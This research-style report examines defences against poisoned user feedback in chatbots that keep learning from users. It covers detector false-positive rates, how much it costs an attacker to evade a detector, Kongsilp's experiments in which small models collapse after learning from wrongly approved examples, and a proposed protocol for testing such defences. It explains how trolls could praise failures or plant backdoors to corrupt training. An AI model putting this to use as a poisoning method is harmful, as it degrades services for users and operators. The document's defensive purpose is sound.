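Suppose an operator collects 1,000,000 ratings, of which 1,000 are hostile. A detector that catches 90 per cent of hostile ratings and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones sounds good. It would remove 900 hostile ratings and 19,980 honest ones, so only about 4 per cent of what it removed would be hostile. The table shows how the same detector would perform with other hostile shares:

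| Hostile share | Hostile ratings removed | Honest ratings removed | Share of removals that are hostile | Hostile ratings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 98% | 50,000 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% | 100 |

SafetyMix, in which half the users are trolls, is close to the top row, while a real service may be closer to the bottom row.

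Losing 2 per cent of honest ratings would do little harm if the losses fell evenly on all users, but the tests on dialects suggest that they might not fall evenly. Human review would recover some honest ratings, but reviewers would have to read about 23 flagged ratings to find each hostile one. At a minute per rating, reading all 20,880 flagged ratings would take 348 hours.

The 100 hostile ratings that remain match the number that made a small model choose false headlines more often in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. That model also learned from 10,000 honest examples, while the operator in this example would still have about 979,000. Nobody has shown that 100 hostile ratings would have the same effect among so many honest ones, but it is also unclear whether the detector has made the service safe.

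The detector does raise the attacker's cost. To get a given number of ratings past it, an attacker must submit

ratings needed ÷ (1 − share caught)

An attacker who wants to get 100 malicious ratings past a detector must submit 1,000 if it catches 90 per cent of them, and 10,000 if it catches 99 per cent. These figures assume that the attacker does not learn to avoid the detector. An attacker who halves the detection rate from 90 to 45 per cent needs to submit 182.

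### What happens over many updates

A single test after an update can miss damage that appears later. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) includes tests against an attack whose harmful behaviour stays hidden until someone trains the model further. In a learning loop, the operator trains the model further at every update.

Kongsilp, whose experiments with polite users appear earlier, followed small models (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) through 127 runs of up to a year. In most runs, the model attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each one. Regular exams on 50 other purchases scored the model from 0 to 100.

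The results depended heavily on the judge that chose each night's lessons. After 14 days, the average scores were:

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Exam score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgment | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgment, after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| No learning | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work did much better at first, averaging 55 on day 7 without the user's comments and 45 with them. In a separate set of year-long runs, models that judged their own work and received the user's comments peaked at about 52 on day 6 and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes ended its year at 61. A one-week test would have made self-judgment look much better than it was.

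Kongsilp then tried a frozen judge, a separate small model that reads the user's reaction and never changes during a run, so the learning model cannot gradually corrupt it. With users who reacted plainly, runs with the first version of this judge averaged 39.7 after 14 days, compared with 16.1 for self-judgment.

The second version, tested with more realistic users, counted polite thanks as success. One shopper received nothing, thanked the model for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after one night, while the other two reached 55 and 57.

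The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and ignores it if not. It mistook only 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the second version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, while the fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up. But by day 60 these four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10 per cent of their lessons were failed attempts. The judge accepted only 10 to 13 per cent of their good attempts, or about two lessons a day. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

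In the customer-service test, customers could not see the result, and 80 per cent of the lessons were failures. The larger model completed 23 per cent of exam tasks at the start and 4 per cent after 30 days. Bad lessons may not explain the whole decline, because models that learned only from true successes also got worse, falling from 23 to 13 per cent, and Kongsilp did not run a comparison without learning.

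Across 97 of the shopping runs, failures among the lessons had a correlation of −0.81 with final scores. This is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. Without the runs judged by true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a frozen judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

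The study had no attackers, but it showed that a few wrongly approved examples can ruin a small model. Training has the same effect whatever the user's motive, so a troll could cause similar damage by praising failures. The third judge would offer little protection, because a false "Perfect, exactly what I needed" is still a clear verdict.

A strict judge could increase a troll's influence. Suppose 10 trolls praise failures and 990 honest users receive good results. If the judge accepts all the trolls' praise but only 12 per cent of the honest successes, the trolls' share of the lessons rises from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. This is an inference from the acceptance rates, because Kongsilp did not run a test with trolls.

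The results do not show that a few votes could ruin a large public chatbot. Each model had a single simulated user and learned from at most six attempts on its first night with a frozen judge, so one failure could dominate the training. The skill was also narrow, because most of the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase, and the collapsed models had mostly stopped buying anything. The experiments are closer to a small model learning on one person's phone than to a service with millions of users.

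### A test that combines these parts

The following protocol is a synthesis of the designs and weaknesses above. No published test appears to combine all of it.

1. **Run matched copies.** Start four copies of one model, with and without the attack and with and without the defence, and give all four the same honest users. Keep a fifth copy frozen to show what learning itself changes. Repeat everything with several random seeds. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) similarly compares each defended model with an undefended twin under an identical attack.

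2. **Give the attacker a realistic role and budget.** Let the attacker choose prompts and votes but not write the chatbot's answers. Try 10, 100 and 1,000 hostile votes with both small and large amounts of honest data, and vary the number of honest votes on the target subject. Record how many accounts, votes and hours each attack takes.

3. **Let the attacker adapt.** Tell the attacker how the defence works and allow a change of tactics after every update. Include a false claim, insecure code, general rudeness and a backdoor, along with honest users who reward flattery. Compare each filter with random deletion of the same amount of data.

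4. **Test before learning.** *AgentAntibody* (2026) describes a design that scores each new case before the system may learn from it, so that the system cannot improve its score by studying the answer. Do the same with each new batch of conversations. Use open-ended questions in ordinary wording, and add forced choices and general benchmarks only as extra checks. If none of 300 independent answers repeats a planted claim, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate on such questions is below about 1 per cent.

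5. **Check the scorer and the filter by hand.** Estimate the scorer's errors separately for each copy. Count how many honest ratings the filter removes, and report the figure separately for different dialects, unusual subjects and complaints about the chatbot.

6. **Continue for at least 60 updates.** Compare every version with the original model as well as with the one before. Stop the attack after 30 updates to see whether honest feedback repairs the damage, then restore an earlier version and measure how much useful learning is lost.

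Testers can then calculate the harm that the defence prevented:

harm prevented = (attacked − clean, without the defence) − (attacked − clean, with the defence)

Suppose that without the defence, the chatbot repeats a false claim in 40 per cent of answers when attacked and 2 per cent when not. With the defence, the figures are 10 and 3 per cent. The defence has cut the attack's effect from 38 percentage points to 7, a reduction of 31, but it has also raised the error rate by one point when nobody is attacking. Testers should report both changes, along with the number of honest ratings lost and the number of votes the attacker needed. They should run the whole test on isolated copies so that the public never talks to a deliberately poisoned model.
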